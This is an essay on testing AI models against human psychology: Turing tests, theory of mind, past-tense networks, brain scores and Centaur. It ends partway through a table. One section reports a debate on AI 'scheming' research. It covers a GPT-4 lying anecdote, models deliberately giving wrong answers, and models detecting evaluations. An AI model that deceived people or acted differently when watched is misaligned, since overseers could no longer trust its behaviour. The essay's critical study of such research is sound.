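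The pair then ran the full three-party game. They first released the results in 2025 and published them in 2026. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as interrogator and human partner. Some of the language models received only background information and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

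The table shows how often the interrogator picked the program as the human. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. If the interrogators had been choosing at random, ELIZA would also have scored about 50 per cent. The result held up in another experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, where GPT-5 scored 59 per cent, Llama 3.1 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Some language models can therefore pass as human in a short conversation with a stranger.

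It is much less clear that the test measures intelligence. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was just as capable but did not reliably beat ELIZA. Among the online participants, ELIZA came close to the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. Some interrogators judged it human because it didn't behave like the AI they expected. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made small talk in 61 per cent. They most often mentioned writing style when explaining their choices.

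GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate is also hard to reconcile with treating the score as a measure of likeness to people, since a perfect copy of a typical participant should win about half the time. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a partner fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which some real people fit better than others. They suggest that the human partners might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. Like the therapist and the paranoid patient, that character has an excuse for short or evasive answers. But this excuse cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person answering the same interrogator.

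In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. In this experiment, people worked that out and wrote it into the persona.

### Tracking what other people believe

Psychological tests avoid some of these problems because researchers decide on the correct answers in advance. The tests that have attracted the most attention concern theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, want or intend. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether a chimpanzee has this ability.

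The usual test is a story about a false belief. A bag contains popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. She reads the label. What does she think is in the bag? A young child who knows about the popcorn often answers "popcorn". To answer "chocolate", the child has to separate what Sam believes from what is true.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve such problems, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them without anyone intending it. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made the bag transparent so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It also answered incorrectly when Sam could not read the label.

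These changes make the problem no harder for someone who is thinking about what Sam can see, but much harder for a system that has learned how stories about mislabelled bags usually end. A language model's training text contains many such stories. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score.

Kosinski's published paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used a stricter method. Each of its 40 tasks had eight stories: one in which a character held a false belief, three close variants in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so it could not succeed by always choosing the label. The oldest models solved none, two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. These results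 answer part of Ullman's objection, but the scores alone cannot rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had learned a wider range of story patterns.

James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but was worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Llama 2 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on the faux pas test, but did worse on irony and hints.

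Follow-up questions showed that both of the faux pas results were misleading. GPT-4 had mostly given no definite answer about whether the speaker knew, but when the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. Llama 2 was apparently biased towards answering that the speaker did not know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. It gave that answer even when the story suggested otherwise.

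Story tests also require only a judgement about someone else. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead used games in which players earn more by anticipating an opponent. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The simplest players repeat choices that have earned rewards. More sophisticated players predict the employer's next choice from past choices, and the most sophisticated also take into account that the employer is making predictions. The researchers programmed the employer to reason in the third way. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned clearly less.

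When the researchers told the weaker models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 matched people's earnings. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini predicted worse than chance, although its earnings rose by more than half. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. Higher earnings are therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent.

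The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. Models have biases about the words "rock", "paper" and "scissors", so the researchers used arbitrary letters instead. GPT-5 adjusted to each level and did better than people. However, people had three seconds for each move and had to remember the earlier ones, while GPT-5 received the earlier moves in writing and could reason at length before it answered.

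GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Evidence that GPT-3.5 could fail a test when the bag was transparent is therefore of little use in judging current models. Sohail and colleagues' results show that a recent model can act on predictions about an opponent, at least in a simple game, but not that it makes those predictions as people do. Differences in time and memory make even the model's scores hard to compare with people's.

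### Controls learned from animals

Psychologists had learned to be wary of impressive performances long before they tested language models. In the early twentieth century, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. His owner was not cheating, and Hans could also answer strangers. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they could not answer themselves, Hans failed. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly made a tiny movement, usually of the head, when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans took this as his signal to stop.

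No number of ordinary arithmetic tests would have exposed Hans's reliance on a cue, because he kept giving the right answers. Pfungst had to remove the cue and leave everything else the same. Ullman's transparent bag test similarly keeps the familiar wording but changes the fact that should determine the answer.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers made similar mistakes when they tried to teach language to apes. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a young chimpanzee, Washoe, almost as a child, and taught her American Sign Language, of which she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as a phrase she had invented. But she might have been naming the water and then the bird. To judge between these explanations, researchers would need to know how often she combined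 signs in ways that made no sense, and nobody had recorded that.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace began a similar project in the 1970s with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. He hoped that Nim would eventually interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted what Nim signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, often by making the signs they expected from him. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs but only five different ones, which he repeated in a jumble to ask for an orange. Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned grammar, only that making plenty of signs brought food or tickling. After he published his results, funding for ape-language research collapsed.

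Summerfield and colleagues accuse the field of having no proper controls. This is a little unfair to the Gardners, who tested Washoe's vocabulary with observers who could not see the pictures she was naming. This ruled out the kind of cue that Hans had used and was good evidence that she could name things, but not that she could form sentences, which was the more exciting claim.

### From ape language to AI "scheming"

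Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They think research on whether AI systems "scheme" is repeating the mistakes of ape-language research. Researchers use "scheming" to mean "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", that is, goals that conflict with what people want. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they think the danger may be real.

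They find that some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. News reports and later papers repeated a story that GPT-4 had hired a worker online and lied to him, but seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing, which GPT-4 couldn't do. Like Washoe's "water bird", the story impresses people partly because they don't know what the humans contributed or how often the model did nothing similar.

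Another complaint is that studies often fail to rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models would do the same if they were simply following instructions. Terrace similarly suggested that Nim was signing at random until he got the orange.

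Summerfield and colleagues think the field lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting aims inside an alarming story, then report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. They suggest trying the same conflict in a harmless story. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavered just as often, the alarming story would have made the behaviour sound worse without adding to the evidence.

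Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is that researchers' wording attributes too much to models. One paper reported that models "often know when they are being evaluated", because they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. Nobody would infer that the program knows whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor, because we can infer little about how an actor behaves at home from his willingness to lock up dissidents on stage.

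Researchers who run such experiments accept much of this, but reply that the evidence needed depends on the claim. Measuring how often models misbehave requires controls and counts. But if a developer says that its model always follows its rules, a single confirmed violation disproves this, even if it took an elaborate and unlikely story to produce. The tests are often meant to find such violations before users do. One example may also be enough to show an ability, if the behaviour is too complicated to be accidental.

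This reply is right about claims that contain the word "always", but a counterexample to such a claim may show little else. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. One bad call proves that the player's calls are not always correct, but only a pattern of calls could show whether the player is cheating.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the language used to describe models. The researchers argue that deception, by definition, means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver does not, so nobody can study it without attributing something like beliefs to the model. They add that if a model plays a character, it is reasonable to describe that character's beliefs and aims, since users mostly deal with the character. Summerfield and colleagues agree that such language is hard to avoid, but ask for evidence that a model has accurate information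 when it gives a false answer, because a model that had the fact wrong could give the same answer.

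## Networks that learn and err like people

Llama 2's high score on the faux pas test obscured how it was answering, but its mistakes on the altered stories revealed it. Psychologists study children's mistakes for the same reason. A child who says "goed" probably didn't copy it from an adult, so the word is a clue to how the child forms past tenses. Neural networks also make mistakes that nobody programmed, and researchers have compared them with people's mistakes since the 1980s.

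### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early learning network, the Mark I Perceptron, at Cornell University in the late 1950s. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes it as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors, designed to sort images.

A perceptron's output unit is either on or off. It comes on when the weighted total of its inputs exceeds a threshold. After each example, the training procedure compares the unit with the correct answer:

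- If the unit is right, nothing changes.
- If it is off and should be on, the weight from every active input goes up by a fixed step, and the threshold goes down by the same step.
- If it is on and should be off, those weights go down and the threshold goes up.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", meaning it should turn on when at least one input is on. Its two weights and its threshold start at 0, the step is 1, and the four possible inputs are presented repeatedly in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The unit makes four mistakes before it gets all four right.

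| Inputs | Unit | Should be | New first weight | New second weight | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Off | On | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | On | Off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Off | On | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | On | Off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This procedure always finds weights that work, if any exist. None exist for "exclusive or", where the unit should come on when exactly one input is on. To stay off when both inputs are off, the unit needs a threshold of zero or more. To come on for either input alone, each input's weight must exceed the threshold. But then their sum exceeds it too, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are on. IISc's *The Perceptron* explains the same limit with a graph. The two "yes" cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the two "no" cases.

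The press heard little about such limits. On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference at which Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) recounts that the *New York Times* reported the Navy's hopes that such a machine would one day walk, talk, see, write, make copies of itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt encouraged these hopes, claiming, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line". The Mark I did learn to tell squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and the letter X from the letter E after 20 examples. These were real achievements for a machine that worked out its own settings, but they had no bearing on whether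 a machine could be conscious.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not compute exclusive or, or solve harder problems such as telling whether a figure is in one piece. A network with a second layer can compute exclusive or. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third comes on when the first is on and the second is off. But Rosenblatt's procedure can't train the units in the middle, because it corrects only units whose right answer the trainer knows. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile".

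Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes this account in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argues that researchers could interpret the proofs in several ways, and that the bleakest interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI, the approach behind the General Problem Solver, was gaining money and authority. His argument allows that the proofs were correct but requires that they settled less than people thought. His earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), describes the controversy as closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

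### From "went" to "goed" and back

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) presented one of the models that reopened the controversy. Rumelhart and McClelland designed it to learn English past tenses and reproduce a well-known sequence in children's speech. Children first use a few common past tenses, many of them irregular, and mostly get them right. Later they begin to make errors such as "goed" or "wented", even on verbs they used to get right. At this stage they can also form the past tense of an invented verb, such as "ricked" from "rick". Over several years, the correct irregular forms replace the errors. The stages overlap, and a child may use "went", "goed" and "wented" in one conversation.

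Many linguists and psychologists took errors like "goed" as evidence that the child had learned a rule, "add -ed", and was applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that a rule might describe the behaviour without being stored anywhere. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on each other, although the wax contains no plan of the pattern.

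Their network received the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. They coded the sounds as follows:

1. They split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the start and end of the word as sounds. "Came" gives start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end.
2. A unit for every possible group would have required more than 42,000 units, and lessons learned about one group would not have carried over to similar ones. They therefore made each unit stand for three *kinds* of sound in a row. The group k-a-m turns on 16 units. One stands for a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, and the middle of "map" turns it on too.
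3. They used 460 such units for the verb and another 460 for the past tense, and connected every unit in the first set to every unit in the second. This gave 211,600 weights, all starting at zero.
4. They also turned on most of the units for similar combinations, so that the network would generalise faster.

The network learned by Rosenblatt's procedure, except that its output units came on partly by chance, so it could produce different outputs for the same verb. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it for ten rounds on only ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 rounds.

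At first the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. Once training included the new verbs, its performance on the common irregular ones dropped. For roughly the next twenty rounds, its output matched forms like "gived" and "gaved" better than the correct "gave", and then it slowly recovered. Psychologists call this drop and recovery a U-shaped curve.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a miniature network with eight inputs and eight outputs to show why a network can learn an exception, then start getting it wrong, and later recover. Each input pattern had three active units, one from units 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stayed the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it got each output unit right about 90 per cent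 of the time. They then added the other sixteen patterns, all regular. Because all the patterns shared the same weights, the regular ones soon pushed unit 7's connections towards swapping, and the network began to get the exception wrong. Once it had nearly stopped making mistakes on the regular patterns, they no longer changed the weights much, and repeated corrections for 1-4-7 could take effect.

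The full network also matched children in finer detail. Errors like "wented" became more common relative to errors like "goed" as training went on. Like preschool children, the network was less likely to add an ending to verbs that already ended in "t" or "d". Both the network and children regularised verbs like "blow" more than verbs like "catch". Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin, who analysed recordings of children's speech collected by several researchers, had suggested that "blew" sounds so unlike "blow" that children don't easily recognise it as the past tense. But the network always received the two forms together, so its difficulty must have had another cause. Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation was that "blew" departs further from the usual pattern than "caught", which at least ends in a "t". The same might be true of children, so the model showed that the accepted explanation was not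 the only possible one.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied at length in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They praised the model for making precise predictions, which they said was almost unheard of in research on how children learn language. But they thought the training schedule had produced the curve. Regular verbs rose from 20 to 80 per cent of the network's vocabulary after the tenth round, exactly when its performance on irregular verbs dropped.

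Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that this change was too abrupt. They defended it by arguing that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know, and that a child's vocabulary grows very quickly at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. Regular verbs made up about half of each child's verbs throughout, and the proportion did not rise before the child began saying things like "goed". Plurals were a further problem, because regular nouns outnumber irregular ones from the start, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

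Pinker and Prince also sketched a learner that uses rules and makes the same mistake. It scores each candidate rule by multiplying the number of verbs that have followed it so far by how well it fits the new verb. Suppose one verb has followed the rule that gives "spoke", which has a fit of 0.75, and two verbs have followed "add -ed", which has a fit of 0.2. "Spoke" wins by 0.75 to 0.4. After two more regular verbs, "add -ed" scores 0.8, and "speaked" wins. They did not offer this as a serious theory, but it shows that we cannot tell from "speaked" alone whether a child uses rules, because learners with and without rules can both give more weight to common patterns and let patterns compete.

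The network's other mistakes were more revealing. Rumelhart and McClelland had tested it on 72 regular verbs that were not in its training. For six of these, including "jump" and "soak", no answer was strong enough to count. For others its answers included:

- "squawked" for "squat"
- "membled" for "mail"
- "toureder" for "tour"
- "typeded" for "type"

Pinker and Prince counted 20 of the 72 as seriously wrong. That count is a little harsh, since "membled" was a weak answer and the network also produced "mailed". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that in a classic experiment, young children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children grow into adults, and no adult has trouble forming the past tense of "soak". They compared a theory that explains only errors to a model of a car engine that imitates its failure to start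 on a cold morning by doing nothing.

They traced these failures to the way the network represented words. Someone who knows the rule can add "-ed" to any verb, however it sounds. The network had nothing that stood for "any verb", only weights between particular combinations of sounds, so it could fail on a verb whose sounds were poorly represented in training. The same coding would have let the network learn a pattern found in no known language, forming the past tense by saying the verb backwards (so that "pit" became "tip"), as easily as it could learn to leave the verb unchanged.

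### Later tests of the past tense

Pinker and Ullman argued that people store irregular forms in memory and compute regular ones with a rule, which they can apply whenever memory fails. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, derived three predictions from this theory. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule on its own. A network account predicts the opposite in each case. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and thought it unclear who had "won", but they found that the network's main ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

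Better networks later avoided many of the original faults. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder network, a type developed for tasks such as translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it does not need Rumelhart and McClelland's awkward coding. Kirov and Cotterell reported that it overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms and handled invented verbs much as people do.

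Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, examined that last result more closely and found that the network's agreement with people's answers varied from one training run to the next. They then treated each run as one participant and combined the results, as psychologists do with people, but the network still fit people's answers less well than an older rule-based model. German plurals are a harder test because no single ending covers most nouns, and *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reported that the same kind of network had limitations there too.

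These findings are compatible with Kirov and Cotterell's success on real verbs. Any adequate model must produce "walked", whatever its method. An invented verb has no correct past tense to learn, so the pattern of people's preferences gives a better idea of how they generalise, and the networks matched that pattern less well.

### Errors learned from people's writing

A shared mistake is usually better evidence than a shared success, as with the dead end that GPS shared with the student. Suppose a machine adds 47 and 28 and answers 65, as a child who forgets to carry would. Suppose also machines that forget to carry give this answer nine times out of ten, while machines with other faults spread their answers evenly over thirty numbers, including 65. The answer is then 27 times as likely from the first kind of machine as from the second, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that this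 machine forgets to carry.

This calculation assumes that the machine did not get its mistake from people. Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network only on correct past tenses, so its "gived" came from the way it learned. If someone trains a machine on the child's exercise book, it may answer 65 whatever method it uses, and the mistake is no longer evidence for one method over another. Language models learn from text that contains many human mistakes, as well as books and articles about those mistakes.

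The best-documented mistake that language models share with people is what psychologists call belief bias. People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion and reject a valid one when they don't. For example, they may accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow, as replacing "roses" with "cats" shows. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes experiments in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, too, were more accurate when an argument agreed with what is known about the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that other researchers have since found similar effects in further kinds of logical inference.

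More recent models also show belief bias, but the rest of their performance looks less human. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), most of the models tested did better when an argument's validity matched the plausibility of its conclusion. But they were much better at judging validity than plausibility, which is the reverse of the usual human pattern and which a test for belief bias alone would not have shown.

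The bias could also have a simpler source. A model trained to predict text learns that "roses are flowers" is a likelier sentence than "roses are not flowers", which could lead it to favour the believable conclusion without having anything like a belief. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that should follow from training on prediction. In one task, every "the" or "a" in a sentence came after its noun, and the model had to swap each pair back. The operation is the same whatever the sentence says, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable sentence. One correct answer ended "and he takes more in", but GPT-4 wrote the more usual "he takes in more".

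People also slip into familiar phrases when they copy out a text, so a proper comparison would test them on the same sentences. But a careful person can swap pairs of words even in nonsense, because the task doesn't depend on whether the result sounds natural. Newer models may no longer make this mistake. Still, the experiment suggests a way to separate the two explanations of belief bias. Researchers could vary how common the wording of a conclusion is while keeping it equally believable. If a model's errors followed the wording and people's didn't, the bias would have different causes in each.

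### Impossible languages

Pinker and Prince objected that the past-tense network could learn to say words backwards. Researchers now test language models for the same fault using "impossible" languages, which break patterns that hold in almost all known languages. One such pattern is that grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting words. If people are born with a bias towards certain kinds of language, a good model of human learning should have more difficulty learning impossible languages than real ones.

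Most experiments take ordinary text, alter it by a fixed procedure, and train one model on the original and another on the altered version. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, on three versions of English and measured loss, the model's error in predicting text.

| Version of English | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 |
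| Negation depends on whether the word count is odd or even | 1.63 |
| Reversed | 1.81 |

The researchers had expected no difference. A perfect predictor would do equally well on English and reversed English, because the probability of a whole sentence is the same whether one works it out from the first word or the last. The difference between the two must therefore come from how the model learns, at least in this experiment.

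The preference is much less clear when researchers include other languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) compared real languages from several families with impossible versions of them, and found that the models' performance did not separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models tended to score about the same on each real language as on its altered versions, and often did better on an altered version. How hard a language was for the model apparently depended more on which language it was than on whether people could speak it.

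*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that even the favourable results prove little. The hardest impossible languages in earlier studies were random shuffles of words, which any learner would find hard because the word order is unpredictable. The models learned several impossible languages that were more orderly almost as easily as English. The paper adds that models need many orders of magnitude more words than a child hears, so their learning differs greatly from a child's even if the final results are alike.

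Supporters of these experiments make a more modest claim. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) argues that models can help researchers find out which biases make human languages learnable. It also points out that evidence about people is limited, because nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language, and adults who learn invented languages in a laboratory already speak a real one. A pattern might therefore be missing from the world's languages even though children could learn it. If so, a model that learned it easily would not differ from a child in that respect.

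Larger models appear to be less selective about which languages they learn. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that the gap between how efficiently models learn real and impossible languages narrowed as the models grew. Random shuffles remained the hardest, since they destroy information about who did what to whom. But the models efficiently learned fully reversed text and a version of English that moves the verb's ending four tokens later, in some cases more efficiently than ordinary language. If children really cannot learn such languages, making a model larger makes it a worse model of how a child learns English, even though its own English improves.

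## Models that predict brain recordings and human choices

Researchers who study mistakes look for a few telling cases, such as "goed" or an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Others give a model a single score for how well it predicts a large set of measurements, either recordings of brain activity or the choices people make in psychology experiments. Both methods usually involve some fitting to part of the human data first, so a good score partly reflects that fitting.

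### How a brain score works

A brain score measures how well the activity inside a network predicts the activity in a brain. The brain activity could be, for example, the responses of one nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looks at 1,000 photographs.

1. They run the same photographs through the network and note how active each unit in one layer is.
2. Using 900 of the photographs, they fit a linear map. This means finding a weight for each unit so that the weighted total of the units' activity comes as close as possible to the cell's firing rate.
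3. They keep those weights fixed and predict the cell's response to the other 100 photographs.
4. They correlate the predictions with the recordings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.
5. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, the best correlation any model could be expected to reach. A cell responds a little differently each time it meets the same photograph, so researchers estimate the ceiling by repeating photographs and checking how well the cell agrees with itself.

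If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Some researchers square both numbers first, so they would report the same result as 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or 56 per cent. This figure is the share of the explainable variance that the model accounts for.

No single unit in the network has to behave like the cell, because the fitting procedure can combine hundreds of units in whatever proportions work best. A high score shows that the layer contains the information needed to predict the cell's responses with a weighted sum, but not whether the network and the brain compute that information in the same way.

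### Early successes in vision and language

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps them recognise objects. Networks that were better at naming objects also tended to predict the cells' responses better, although nobody had trained them on brain data. The best network accounted for about half of the explainable variance. Its top layer best matched the inferior temporal cortex, and the layer below best matched V4, an earlier stage of visual processing. This order is better evidence than the score alone, because the researchers fitted each layer separately and the fitting did not favour the right order.

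Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did something similar for language in 2021, using brain recordings of people reading or listening to sentences. They found that models better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, and on some recordings the best models came close to the noise ceiling. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that Schrimpf's team presented the models only as simplified approximations of some aspects of language processing. Puzzlingly, some networks scored fairly well before any training, when they could not yet predict words.

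### Objections to brain scores

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued against these comparisons in 2023. Their main objection was that ordinary photographs mix many features together. Suppose a cell responds to the outline of an animal and a network responds to fur. Most photographs that contain one also contain the other, so the linear map can predict the cell's response from the network's fur detectors. To show that the cell and the network respond to different features, an experimenter has to separate those features, for instance by showing a furry chair.

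In controlled experiments, networks often behave unlike people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People mostly called them cats, while standard networks mostly called them elephants. Psychologists have run a great many controlled experiments like this, and Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should use them to judge models of vision. They also argued that the purpose of a model is to explain vision, and that prediction is only a means to that end.

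Several of the field's leading researchers replied, including James DiCarlo, Yamins and Schrimpf, who developed Brain-Score, a public ranking of models. They argued that a theory of vision has to work on actual images, which most psychological theories cannot do, and proposed adding the psychologists' experiments to the ranking as further tests. A network could then fail some tests and still be the best model available. Another group replied that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the rest.

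The two sides agreed that networks would be important in modelling vision and that psychology should help to test them. They still disagreed about what a high score means. Adding the cat-elephant pictures to a ranking would penalise networks that rely on texture, which answers part of the objection. But if the ranking averages that result with dozens of scores from ordinary photographs, a network can make up for the failure with its other scores, even though Bowers and colleagues think the failure shows that it recognises objects in the wrong way.

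### Confounds, and whether better networks are better brain models

Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found a different problem when they reanalysed the language recordings in 2024 and 2025. Brain signals drift slowly, so the recording for one sentence in a passage resembles those for the sentences just before and after it. If researchers choose the held-out sentences at random, most of them have neighbours in the data used for fitting. A predictor based only on when each sentence occurred could then outperform the language models. When the team held out whole passages, simple properties such as a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for the scores of untrained networks. This largely explains why untrained networks had scored so well.

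The link between ability and brain score has also weakened. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported in 2025 that as image networks reached and then passed human accuracy, their match with primate vision levelled off and on some measures got worse. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision networks and found that with increasing size, the networks' behaviour kept getting closer to people's, but their match with brain recordings stopped improving. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' brain scores rose while the models were learning grammar, but that once a model predicted words better than people do, further gains in prediction no longer went with a better brain score.

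One would expect this if there are several good ways to recognise objects or predict words. A weak network can improve by picking up regularities that brains also use. Beyond human level, further gains have to come from something people do not do, so there is no reason for them to make the network more like a brain.

### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to model people's choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They compiled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. Many of the experiments involve gambling, learning from rewards or sorting things into categories.

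They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices in these texts, counting only errors on the choices themselves. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them. For example, a table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million entries. The addition to it is the product of two thin tables, 8,192 by 8 and 8 by 8,192, which together have about 131,000 entries. Across the whole model, the number of added weights was 0.15 per cent of the number of original weights. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

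Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they calculated the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that Centaur gave to what the person did. A model that guesses between two options gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. Centaur's mean loss was 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 64 per cent for each choice. Llama without the fine-tuning had a loss of 0.58. The 14 established cognitive and statistical models used for comparison, each built for a particular kind of task, had a loss of 0.56.

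Centaur did better than these specialised models in all but one of the experiments they covered. The 14 models covered most of the 160 experiments but not all, so the number of wins must be somewhat lower than the 159 out of 160 often reported, including by Bowers, Puebla and colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. The comparison also favoured Centaur, because it could use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions, while each specialised model used a single set of parameters for everyone. Psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately.

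The harder tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. One changed the story in the two-step task, where a first choice usually leads to one of two places and a second choice there may bring a reward. The story was about spaceships in the training data and magic carpets in the test. Another test added a third slot machine to a gambling task that originally had two. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a subject the team had deliberately kept out of the training data.

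| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
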